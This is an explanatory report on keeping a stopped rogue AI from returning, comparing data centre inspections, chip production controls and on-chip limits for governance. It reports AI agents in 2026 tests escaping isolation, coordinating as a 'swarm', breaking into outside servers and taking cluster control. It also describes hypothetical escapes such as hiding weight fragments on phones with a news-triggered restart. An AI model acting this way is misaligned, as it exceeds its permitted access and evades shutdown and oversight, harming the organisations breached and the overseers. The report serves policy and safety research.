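# Preventing a rogue AI from being rebuilt after an incident: data centre inspections, chip supply controls and limits built into chips

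## How a stopped AI could come back, and what can be controlled

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control. Most research on rogue AI concerns prevention, and a smaller body of work covers how to shut such a system down. The period after a successful shutdown has received less attention, although the danger may not be over. Even if the authorities have stopped the AI and banned anyone from running, copying or modifying the model, the same system or a closely related one may return. Here, "rebuild" covers every such return, whether someone restarts a copy, alters a related model or trains a new one.

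Three measures against a rebuild recur in the literature. Governments could have inspectors search data centres for banned models, control who makes and receives AI chips, or require chips with built-in limits that block unapproved work. The people who proposed these measures mostly wanted to slow or halt AI development before a disaster, so the measures may not suit a world in which the dangerous model already exists. Whether they do depends largely on what a model physically is and what it takes to make and run one.

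### Weights, chips and computation

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is old but a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions, which the leading laboratories seldom do. It has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. Llama is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the file.

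Training produces the weights. The computer starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the model predicts text well, which in Llama's case took some 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and Llama's training took about 3.8 × 10^25 of them. AI chips do this work, and most are graphics processors, or GPUs, adapted for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a common unit for comparing stocks of different chips, performs at most just under 10^15 FLOP per second. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 1,200 years to train Llama. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which would need about eleven weeks.

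Developers house the chips in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with the power and cooling to run them. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them, like the one the company xAI started up in Memphis in 2024, needs up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone.

Post-training means further adjusting a finished model. It turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent and teaches it to decline certain requests, but it can also remove those refusals. The compute required varies widely. By a standard rule of thumb, six FLOP per weight per token, adjusting Llama on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in its original training. The long reinforcement learning runs that laboratories now give their best models take far more. Inference means running the finished model. It takes roughly two FLOP per weight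 for each token, and two ordinary AI servers with eight H100s each can hold all of Llama at full precision.

### Four routes to a rebuild

The most direct way for a stopped AI to come back is through a hidden copy. Before the shutdown, the AI or a person helping it stores its weights somewhere the authorities don't look, and a program or an accomplice later runs them. This requires enough chips for inference but very little know-how, since the software for running models is public and a capable AI could have left instructions.

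People may also run the weights on purpose. If the rogue AI began as an open-weight model, thousands of people may already have the file, and a ban cannot get those copies back. If it was a closed model, a thief or a departing employee may have taken a copy. Anyone running the model would need the same physical resources as a hidden copy, but would also have money, a legal identity and perhaps the protection of a state.

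Post-training might also bring out the dangerous behaviour in a related model, such as an earlier version of the banned model, a smaller model trained on the same data, or an open-weight model of similar ability from elsewhere. This could happen deliberately or through carelessness. It requires somewhat more chips, some skill in choosing data and methods, and the related model's weights, which may be legal to possess.

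Lastly, a developer could train a new system that has the same flaw. This does not require the old weights, but it does require large numbers of chips and the know-how of a leading laboratory, much of which is held in code and by staff. If nobody has established what went wrong in the original system, a well-meaning competitor using similar methods might reproduce the flaw without noticing.

All four routes need chips, which are also the hardest input to smuggle or reproduce. Anyone can copy a file of weights, and people can spread know-how by changing jobs or publishing, but only dozens of factories in the world can make advanced chips. This is why almost every proposal addresses hardware. However, the number of chips needed differs by orders of magnitude between routes. A control designed to catch a training run on 16,000 chips would miss a copy of the same model running on 16. In *Pulling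 the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study of whether American officials could cut an AI's electricity, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the buildings that could run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it.

### Why containment is not the end

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the fullest account of the stages of response. The first stage, containment, stops the incident by taking away the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that the AI depends on. He grades the containment measures by severity. The mildest affect at most a single facility. The next grade shuts down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and severs networks, and the most severe switches off power and production on a scale that would itself harm billions of people. In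 the second stage, threat neutralization, the authorities eliminate whatever remains of the AI. Recovery then repairs the damage done by both the AI and the containment.

The order matters because containment works by depriving an AI of what it needs to operate, such as power or network access. The deprived AI does no harm, but it may still exist, dormant or confined, and when the authorities restore its access, they also restore the conditions in which it was dangerous. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment too early "resets the clock". A second incident could be worse than the first, since the AI would have learnt from its failed attempt.

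Gruetzemacher's example is a system that splits its weights and hides the pieces on a large number of consumer devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program sends a prepared prompt and the AI starts again across the scattered devices. Gruetzemacher concedes that it would run very slowly and would first need access to many devices. Storage is no great obstacle, since Llama's 810 gigabytes, cut into one-gigabyte pieces, would fit on 810 phones, or on several thousand with spare copies. Slowness may not protect anyone for long if the restarted system needs only enough speed to rent or steal a proper server.

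Gruetzemacher's rule is to hold each measure until verification confirms that the threat is gone, but his framework covers neither detection nor verification, so it gives officials no way to tell when neutralization is complete. Meanwhile, the costs of containment and the pressure to end it grow daily. He says that leaving some of the containment in place indefinitely would certainly work. He thinks replacing the network and computing equipment outright would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had already come close to existential.

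The three measures against a rebuild can be read as an attempt to make that permanent containment bearable. Electricity and the internet would come back, but restrictions would stay on the one kind of hardware that a large AI needs. (Gruetzemacher himself puts more weight on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand both an incident and its containment.) The measures would also have to deal with people who run a leaked file and laboratories that train the same flaw into a new model, because his second stage, threat neutralization, covers only what the AI has left behind.

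Even more drastic emergency options would probably leave a copy of the AI on an unplugged hard drive intact. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined three such options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. The first is to detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each blast would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 of them. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and an AI might also restore itself from backups. The second option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the twelve operators of the root servers, which help computers find sites by name, have their headquarters in the United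 States, but software can use numerical addresses instead of names, and traffic has too many alternative paths for anyone to cut them all. Vermeer notes that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, not eradicate it. The third option is a "hunter/killer" AI that spreads from machine to machine and deletes the rogue one. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more promising, though highly speculative, and suspects that humans might be unable to control a hunter with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI.

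### Restricting training, post-training and inference

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sort the powers a government might need for long-term control into three capacities: restricting training (for instance, by capping the FLOP used in a training run), restricting post-training, and restricting inference. These correspond closely to the routes by which a stopped AI could come back. Only restricting inference addresses a hidden copy or a leaked file, because running either one requires no training. Restricting post-training addresses an altered relative of the stopped AI, and restricting training addresses a new system with the old flaw.

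Barnett and colleagues observe that where dangerous systems already exist, governance has to focus on inference, and measures specific to training become less relevant. That seems right for surviving copies but less clearly right for the situation as a whole, since deleting every copy of a model does not stop another laboratory from training its equivalent. After an incident, a government would probably want all three capacities, with control of inference the most urgent and, because inference needs so few chips, the hardest to achieve.

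Their paper also contains the published plan closest to this situation, called "Last-minute Wake-up". It assumes that world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. In the first of its two phases, the authorities deal with the emergency. They trace the hardware running the rogue AI, for example through its internet addresses. They make it harder for the AI to spread, for example by requiring cloud companies and online job markets to check that their customers are real people. They also shut down the data centres concerned. In the second phase, governments set up worldwide monitoring of AI computing. Depending on how good verification methods are by then, they could switch chips off altogether or allow certain approved work. The main measure is strict limits on training, alongside a ban on research into more efficient algorithms, tighter security for model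 weights and limits on the release of models.

Two features of the plan are poorly suited to a model that has already escaped. The plan relies mainly on a cap on training and treats controls on post-training and inference as measures that "may" be necessary. If copies could be at large, those controls have to take priority over the cap. Under the plan, consumer computers would ideally go unmonitored unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work has come to need very little computation. After an escape, or with an open-weight model, the first exception may well apply from the outset, and monitoring would then extend to gaming PCs. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the monitoring of consumer hardware low in technological readiness, meaning that it lacked even a working prototype. They gave on-chip limits the same rating, but rated periodic data centre inspections and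 the verifiable closure of chip factories high.

The plan also sets no test for when the first phase may end. It acknowledges that tracing a rogue AI could turn out to be "effectively impossible" and leaves open whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These break-ins are the closest real events to the scenario.

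OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. The company was running models on 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but during earlier training agents had discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server for software packages, and that a flaw in the server let them reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on the exercises rebuilt this message board, called themselves a "swarm", divided up the work and looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. By 19 July they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

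Anthropic's cases were smaller. The company described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth, from January, that it had missed in its first search. In all four, an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the model had been told in its instructions that it had no connection. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave the same model internet access and then saw it take unauthorised actions. Meta has also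 said that its models hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These incidents fall well short of an AI at large. The agents were trying to get the answers to test questions. In its later assessment, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's findings are less reassuring, because its agents did coordinate, and some moved from their own exercises to collecting access and credentials for the group. But OpenAI reported no case of an agent copying its own weights outside the company. The companies could stop the activity by ordinary means because the models ran on hardware they controlled. OpenAI (2026) reported that it then "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model chiefly responsible. This is a real but very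 small example of keeping a stopped model stopped, and it was easy because the company held the weights and had never released them.

Other details of the incidents are more troubling. Agents first reached the internet from OpenAI's systems on 26 May, and a team noticed some of this activity within days, but the company did not connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. The agents also used one of the outside accounts they took over to store data. Agents trying to survive would have had several weeks and some outside storage, although copying out a frontier model's weights is a much larger task than anything they are known to have tried.

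The incidents also bear on whether a new model could inherit an old flaw. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's conduct partly to "biased reasoning", a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It searched its training data for the origin but found no single root cause. It then tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the same situation. Mythos 5 had been willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer models took such action in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Still, their developer had every reason to remove the fault and had all the records of the earlier model, whereas a rival without those records would not know what to look for.

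### Whether governments have a plan for afterwards

No government is publicly known to have adopted a plan for the period after containment. Unpublished plans may exist, and the available studies are largely American or British, so the evidence is weaker for other countries. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found that governments lacked a common framework for analysing loss-of-control incidents and that there was no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. In May 2026, Gruetzemacher could not tell from public information how well American plans for societal resilience would hold up if critical infrastructure were lost nationwide. Companies have done some contingency planning, but the scenarios described in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) concern public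 anger at the industry.

The limited activity so far concerns shutdown. In July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the means to slow, suspend or stop them, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues doubt that American authorities could currently carry out even the bluntest version of such an order, cutting a data centre's electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough, and that backup generators might keep the site running anyway. They also list how each step of an escalating response can fail, and note that a shutdown by the developer can fail because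 copies are already running on machines the developer does not control.

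## The case for gathering AI chips in openly inspected data centres

Inspectors can watch only the chips they know about and can visit only a limited number of sites. Under open inspection, governments would therefore first gather nearly all AI chips in declared data centres, meaning sites whose chips the authorities know about and may inspect. They would then let inspectors in, including inspectors from rival countries.

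*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for gathering AI chips in openly inspected data centres. It is a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary, meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would run the scheme through a technical body. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of them had earlier listed the technical requirements for a halt. They describe their numbers as best guesses and say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. No government has tried the scheme, so the case for it relies on reasoning and calculations.

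### The procedure, from search to scrapping

The rules apply to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would not be covered, but adding a third in the same building would mean that all three were. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a cluster of that size is about as large as one at a well-funded university laboratory.

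In April 2026 MIRI added a second test, which it explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster now also counts if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The change makes it more expensive to train a large model secretly on thousands of small clusters, each below the limit.

States would first locate their chips, mainly by making owners report them and by checking sales records. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to bring every covered cluster into a declared data centre. Most large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The sites would have to be few enough to monitor, and inspectors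 should be able to reach them from an international airport within about 12 hours. States would not be allowed to split up a cluster to get under the limit.

By the same deadline, each state would give the technical body a register of the chips in every covered cluster, with their location, type, number, connections to each other and, where available, serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, a state would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, a state could move chips first and report as soon as practicable.

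Declared sites would have to accept continuous monitoring. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reports from the operator on what the chips are doing. If the technical body decides that these methods can't give enough assurance about a site, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors verify that they stay off.

Under the last rule, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials have supervised its destruction and issued a certificate, and nobody may resell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report a thousand chips as defective, repair them and install them somewhere else. A parallel monitoring system at the factories would add newly made chips to the register.

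The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the paper's own estimates. According to the timeline in its appendix, the authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but clusters of between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. This delay matters little for a ban on training, because most chips are in a few large sites and small clusters train slowly, but it matters much more if the authorities are looking for a copy of a finished model.

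### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computation used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities beforehand, though they would rather limit the abilities themselves. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, give officials supervised access to all the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could examine intermediate versions of the model and order a pause. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with possible exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

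The lower limit was set at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless and hobbyists would not reach it by accident. The upper limit is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the frontier in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 40 times the upper limit.

The draft sets the limit low to leave room for algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a tenfold safety margin lasts about two years. MIRI has since published an analysis suggesting that, for developers catching up with the frontier, the computation needed might fall to a sixtieth each year, in which case the same margin lasts about seven months. Because algorithmic progress erodes the margin, the draft also restricts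 research into better algorithms.

A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training and is aimed at models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these have public weights. The draft rests on the judgement that it is infeasible to stop people from using such models but feasible to stop them from making large modifications. It therefore leaves existing open-weight models in use, which is reasonable only as long as none of them is the rogue AI.

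### How long 16 chips would take

A short calculation links the cluster limit to the training limits. Training time equals the total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which lets an H100 perform about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. They also assume a utilisation of 50 per cent, which they consider realistic but optimistic.

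Sixteen H100s would then deliver 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would need about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, or two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double. The times for clusters of other sizes, under the same assumptions, are shown below beside the paper's estimate of the date by which the authorities would have registered them.

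| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

An undeclared cluster of 16 could therefore complete a run that needs monitoring, but would be impractically slow for a prohibited one. With a limit of 100, a cheat could finish a prohibited run in four months. A limit well below 16 would slow cheats further, but the authorities would have to find many more owners, and the paper already expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. It leaves open a later reduction to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published by If Anyone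 Builds It to accompany a book on superintelligence, has the same limit of 16 and notes that this is twice the level the book treats as clearly safe.

The best defence of a limit as low as 16 H100s is that it has to allow for better algorithms and for many small clusters working together. One could object that it is far too strict, since the largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 16 H100s for about a thousand years, and the resulting models caused no catastrophe. But that time is for a single cluster using 2025 algorithms. The choice of limit therefore depends heavily on how much progress one expects, and how soon.

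### Open inspection or intelligence services alone

A government could instead rely on its intelligence services to monitor data centres. They don't need anyone's consent, don't reveal secrets to foreign inspectors, and can look in places a rival has chosen not to declare. Scher and colleagues think they could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, power supply and heat. However, a site with a tenth as many chips could finish a prohibited run in 12 days.

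Finding a building also does not show what its chips are doing. Satellite images and power readings can show that a site is busy, but they reveal little about whether it is training a new model or running an old one. The paper argues that inspectors will need physical access until there are remote methods that a determined state can't defeat.

The duty to declare also changes what an accuser has to prove. Suppose a satellite finds a warehouse holding 2,000 AI chips. If the law lets people keep chips anywhere, the owner can say the chips are simulating the weather, and the accuser has to show otherwise, perhaps with evidence that would expose a spy. Under the draft, the undeclared cluster is itself the violation, whatever it was computing. A technician who installs the cooling in an unregistered server room can likewise report it without knowing anything about the model, and the draft would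 protect such whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

Intelligence reassures only the government that holds it. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher explains that countries will want to check for themselves that others are following the rules. The draft's commentary predicts that China will assume the United States is hiding chips and that the United States will assume the same of China. Inspectors at declared sites can't disprove either suspicion, but they can reduce the doubt. Once they have counted the registered chips, each side can compare the total with sales records and focus on any chips that are unaccounted for.

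Lastly, Scher and colleagues expect open sites to deter governments from breaking out of the agreement. A government would expect to fail, because chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. Its breakout time could still be short, because the chips would remain in working order. By the arithmetic above, a site with 100,000 H100s could carry out a run as large as the biggest of 2025 in about two months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem but are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough. That is a judgement about politics, which the calculation can't support.

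Open and covert monitoring can be combined, at least in part. The draft has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services, and it forbids states to hide chips from satellites. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) similarly combines methods that one country can use alone with methods that need the other's cooperation, in a scenario that begins after a warning shot. The argument for openness is a strong reason not to rely on intelligence gathering alone, but a much weaker reason to scale it back, because a state that cheats can leave sites undeclared.

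After an incident, inspections would not deter a surviving copy of a rogue AI in the way they might deter a government, but they could deter the people it depends on, such as cloud companies, landlords and technicians. Reassuring governments would probably matter more than before. Each might suspect that another had kept the stopped model to study it or use it as a weapon, and would have little reason to believe a denial that inspectors could not check.

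### Trade secrets, privacy and other costs

Scher and colleagues list the main drawbacks of their proposal. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new powers.

Monitoring training runs could leak a developer's trade secrets, which are contained in its code and data. The data may also include medical records, bank details or classified material. The draft would therefore have officials examine this material on site or through secure channels, require a log of who has seen it, and forbid inspectors to take away data or storage devices. These rules protect against careless inspectors better than against spies. Equipment can also leak information indirectly, for example through its power use. In May 2026, MIRI published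 a survey of defences that data centres could install against such leaks.

The register would be sensitive because it would show where the world's computing power is. The technical body would have to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China, so a third country that joined would be disclosing its sites to both. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Gathering chips in fewer places would make an attack more rewarding. The draft counts this vulnerability as an advantage when the target is a state that breaks the rules, but the register would be just as useful to an aggressor.

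The draft answers the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, it argues, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. This is a good reply to critics who would let the race continue, but it is weaker after an incident, when the alternative may be some other way of keeping a particular model from returning. There is precedent for continuously inspecting private businesses. The draft notes that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

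How much computing would be lost under the scheme depends on when it starts. In a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) judged that the technical tools for checking what chips do were not ready to deploy. He thought a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that governments could probably verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which in one scheme includes installing purpose-built hardware. The effort so far has been modest. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

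### What would have to change once a banned model exists

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for a world in which no one has yet built a dangerous AI system. "We need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained," they write. Once such a system exists, governments would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive. This is probably because inspectors can check a training run by looking at a developer's code and data, but may have to read customers' questions and the model's answers to check inference.

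The draft would still make it much harder for a developer to train a new system with the old flaw. A training run on the scale of Llama's would be far over the limit, and an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about 76 years to complete it. The draft would also restrict how far a surviving copy could multiply. If one copy needs 16 H100s, a site with 100,000 could run 6,250 copies, but inspectors there would have a chance to notice. The other routes to a rebuild remain largely open, and closing them would take several changes.

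The first is a ban on the model itself. The draft forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence, but a rogue AI could do serious harm without being able to destroy humanity, so this ban might not cover it. The draft also lets declared data centres keep running existing models. A new article would have to forbid anyone from running, copying, keeping or modifying a named model, including compressed and altered versions. Otherwise, someone could evade the ban by slightly changing the model's weights.

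The cluster limit would be too high. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could lawfully keep unregistered, can run Llama at full precision. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the full-precision weights but enough for a 405-gigabyte version that stores each weight in one byte. To catch every usable copy of a model like this, the limit would have to cover single servers. For smaller models it would have to cover home computers, which the authors doubt anyone could monitor. They consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

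The post-training limits would also be too high. Post-training Llama on 100 million tokens would take only about a fortieth of the compute at which monitoring begins. The only sensible threshold for the banned model and its close relatives is zero. Inspectors might enforce that inside declared sites, but elsewhere enforcement would depend mostly on the threat of punishment.

Inspectors would also need different methods and wider powers. One of the draft's simpler safeguards is to connect chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a site with slow connections can run models but can't easily train them. That safeguard is useless if running the model is itself banned. Inspectors would have to establish which model a site is running and search its storage for inactive copies, and the rule against inspectors removing storage devices would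 need an exception for banned weights. The draft also gives inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence sites. After an incident, those are among the more likely places for a state to keep a banned copy, so the exemption would need to be narrower.

The draft's timetable would have to change most. It starts with the largest clusters because they train fastest, and lets sites keep operating while officials register them. A surviving copy could restart on a small cluster long before the 120 days were up, let alone two years. It would be safer to keep chips switched off until inspectors had registered and searched each site. No government would accept this in ordinary times, but after an incident many data centres might already be shut to contain the AI. The authorities could then make registration a condition of reopening, which would give owners a strong reason to come forward.

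The head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds and the cluster limit if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Turning a ban on training into a ban on running a particular model would probably require a formal amendment, because it changes the purpose of the articles. Both countries would have to consent to that too, and the model might have been built in one of them.

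## The case for stopping or rationing the production of AI chips

Factories ship millions of AI chips a year, and each shipment puts any register of them out of date. Under production controls, governments would act before the chips ship, limiting how many are made, which designs are allowed, or who may buy them. Inspectors would then have fewer chips to track, and rule-breakers would have fewer to obtain.

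### From a complete halt to licensed sales

Barnett and colleagues describe the strictest version, a Chip Production Moratorium. Governments would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide by closing advanced fabs (factories that make computer chips), watching for new ones and controlling the equipment and materials that fabs need. The plan assumes that the hardware for dangerous AI "may not yet have been built". In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If dangerous AI needs that growth, they think a halt could delay it by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or on research. As a last resort, one state could impose the halt alone, and the prospect of this might persuade its rivals to negotiate.

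An incident would show that the hardware to run a rogue AI already exists, so the estimate of decades would no longer apply. The case for halting chip production would then depend on what the chips already installed could do.

A cap on chip production is milder than a halt. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. Its two regulatory tools are production quotas and export controls. They compare the system to taxation, with the quota as the tax code. Licences and customer checks prevent most violations in advance, as payroll deductions do, and supply chain audits catch much of the rest. They think a cap would fail without chip tracing and technical limits on the hardware.

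The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also have the United States and China set annual limits on chip production together. The limits would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but prevent stockpiling. Without limits, a state could lawfully accumulate chips, then leave the agreement and build a dangerous AI before anyone could react. The draft gives no figure for the limits.

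Governments could also let fabs make any number of chips, but only of approved designs. The obvious use of this power is to approve only chips with built-in limits on what they can compute.

The mildest option is to control sales of AI chips without limiting production. Under the draft, members could normally sell AI chips to one another as long as the technical body tracked them, but sales to non-members would normally be refused. Any transfer of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. This rule is stricter because a fab can produce chips for many years, while a chip is useful for a few, and a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

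It is possible to switch between these options. The draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors can't monitor and let it resume once they can. If monitoring failed generally, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips. They acknowledge that even a ban would need some inspection, to confirm that the plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

### The supply chain from lithography machine to server

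Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no fabs. Its chips pass through a series of specialised suppliers, and at several steps one to three companies hold nearly the whole market. Scher and colleagues reported the share given for TSMC in November 2025. Such shares change slowly because an advanced fab takes years to build.

| Step | Leading companies | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|
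| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Deliveries, serial numbers, spare parts, service visits |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors; Samsung and Intel follow | Use of power, water and chemicals; number of wafers started; masks in use |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Memory stacks made and shipped |
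| Packaging | TSMC, with smaller roles for companies such as ASE and Amkor | Processors and memory going in, finished chips coming out |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and other mostly Taiwanese manufacturers | Serial numbers and delivery addresses |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Each of these is about the size of a bus and depends on regular servicing by its maker, so it would be hard to hide and harder to keep running in secret. The patterns come from a set of plates called masks, and every chip design needs its own set. An inspector enforcing a list of approved designs could therefore check the masks instead of the finished chips.

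According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Newer designs have begun to move to TSMC's next process. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips, and packaging joins these stacks to the processor. Until this step, an AI chip looks like a phone processor. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring the production of memory and processors, the steps that follow, and key inputs such as lithography machines.

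Inspectors could compare the records of each production step with those of the next. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so 50 million stacks are enough for at most 10 million H100s. If the packaging plants report only 8 million finished chips, 10 million stacks are missing. They may have been stored, discarded or used in 2 million undeclared chips. The comparison can't be exact because every step spoils some material. If inspectors could estimate normal waste only to within 2 per cent of production, a producer of 10 million chips could hide 200,000 of them. By the previous section's calculation, 65,000 H100s could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about three months.

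### Why an idle fab is easier to verify than a permitted computation

The main argument for a complete halt is that it has no such margin, because the permitted number of new chips is zero. Inspectors who monitor computing have to tell lawful from unlawful work on the same chips, whereas under a moratorium they only need to establish that nobody is making advanced chips. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could each confirm this for themselves "with ease", using methods such as satellite images and electricity measurements. Fabs are also few, large, expensive and fragile.

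Their ratings of technological readiness support the argument. They rate readiness as high for detecting new fabs and closing existing ones, but only medium for inspecting working fabs and controlling equipment and materials, and low for checking that new chips contain working on-chip limits. Stopping production, the strictest option, is therefore easier to verify than the options that preserve more of the industry, which need better inspectors.

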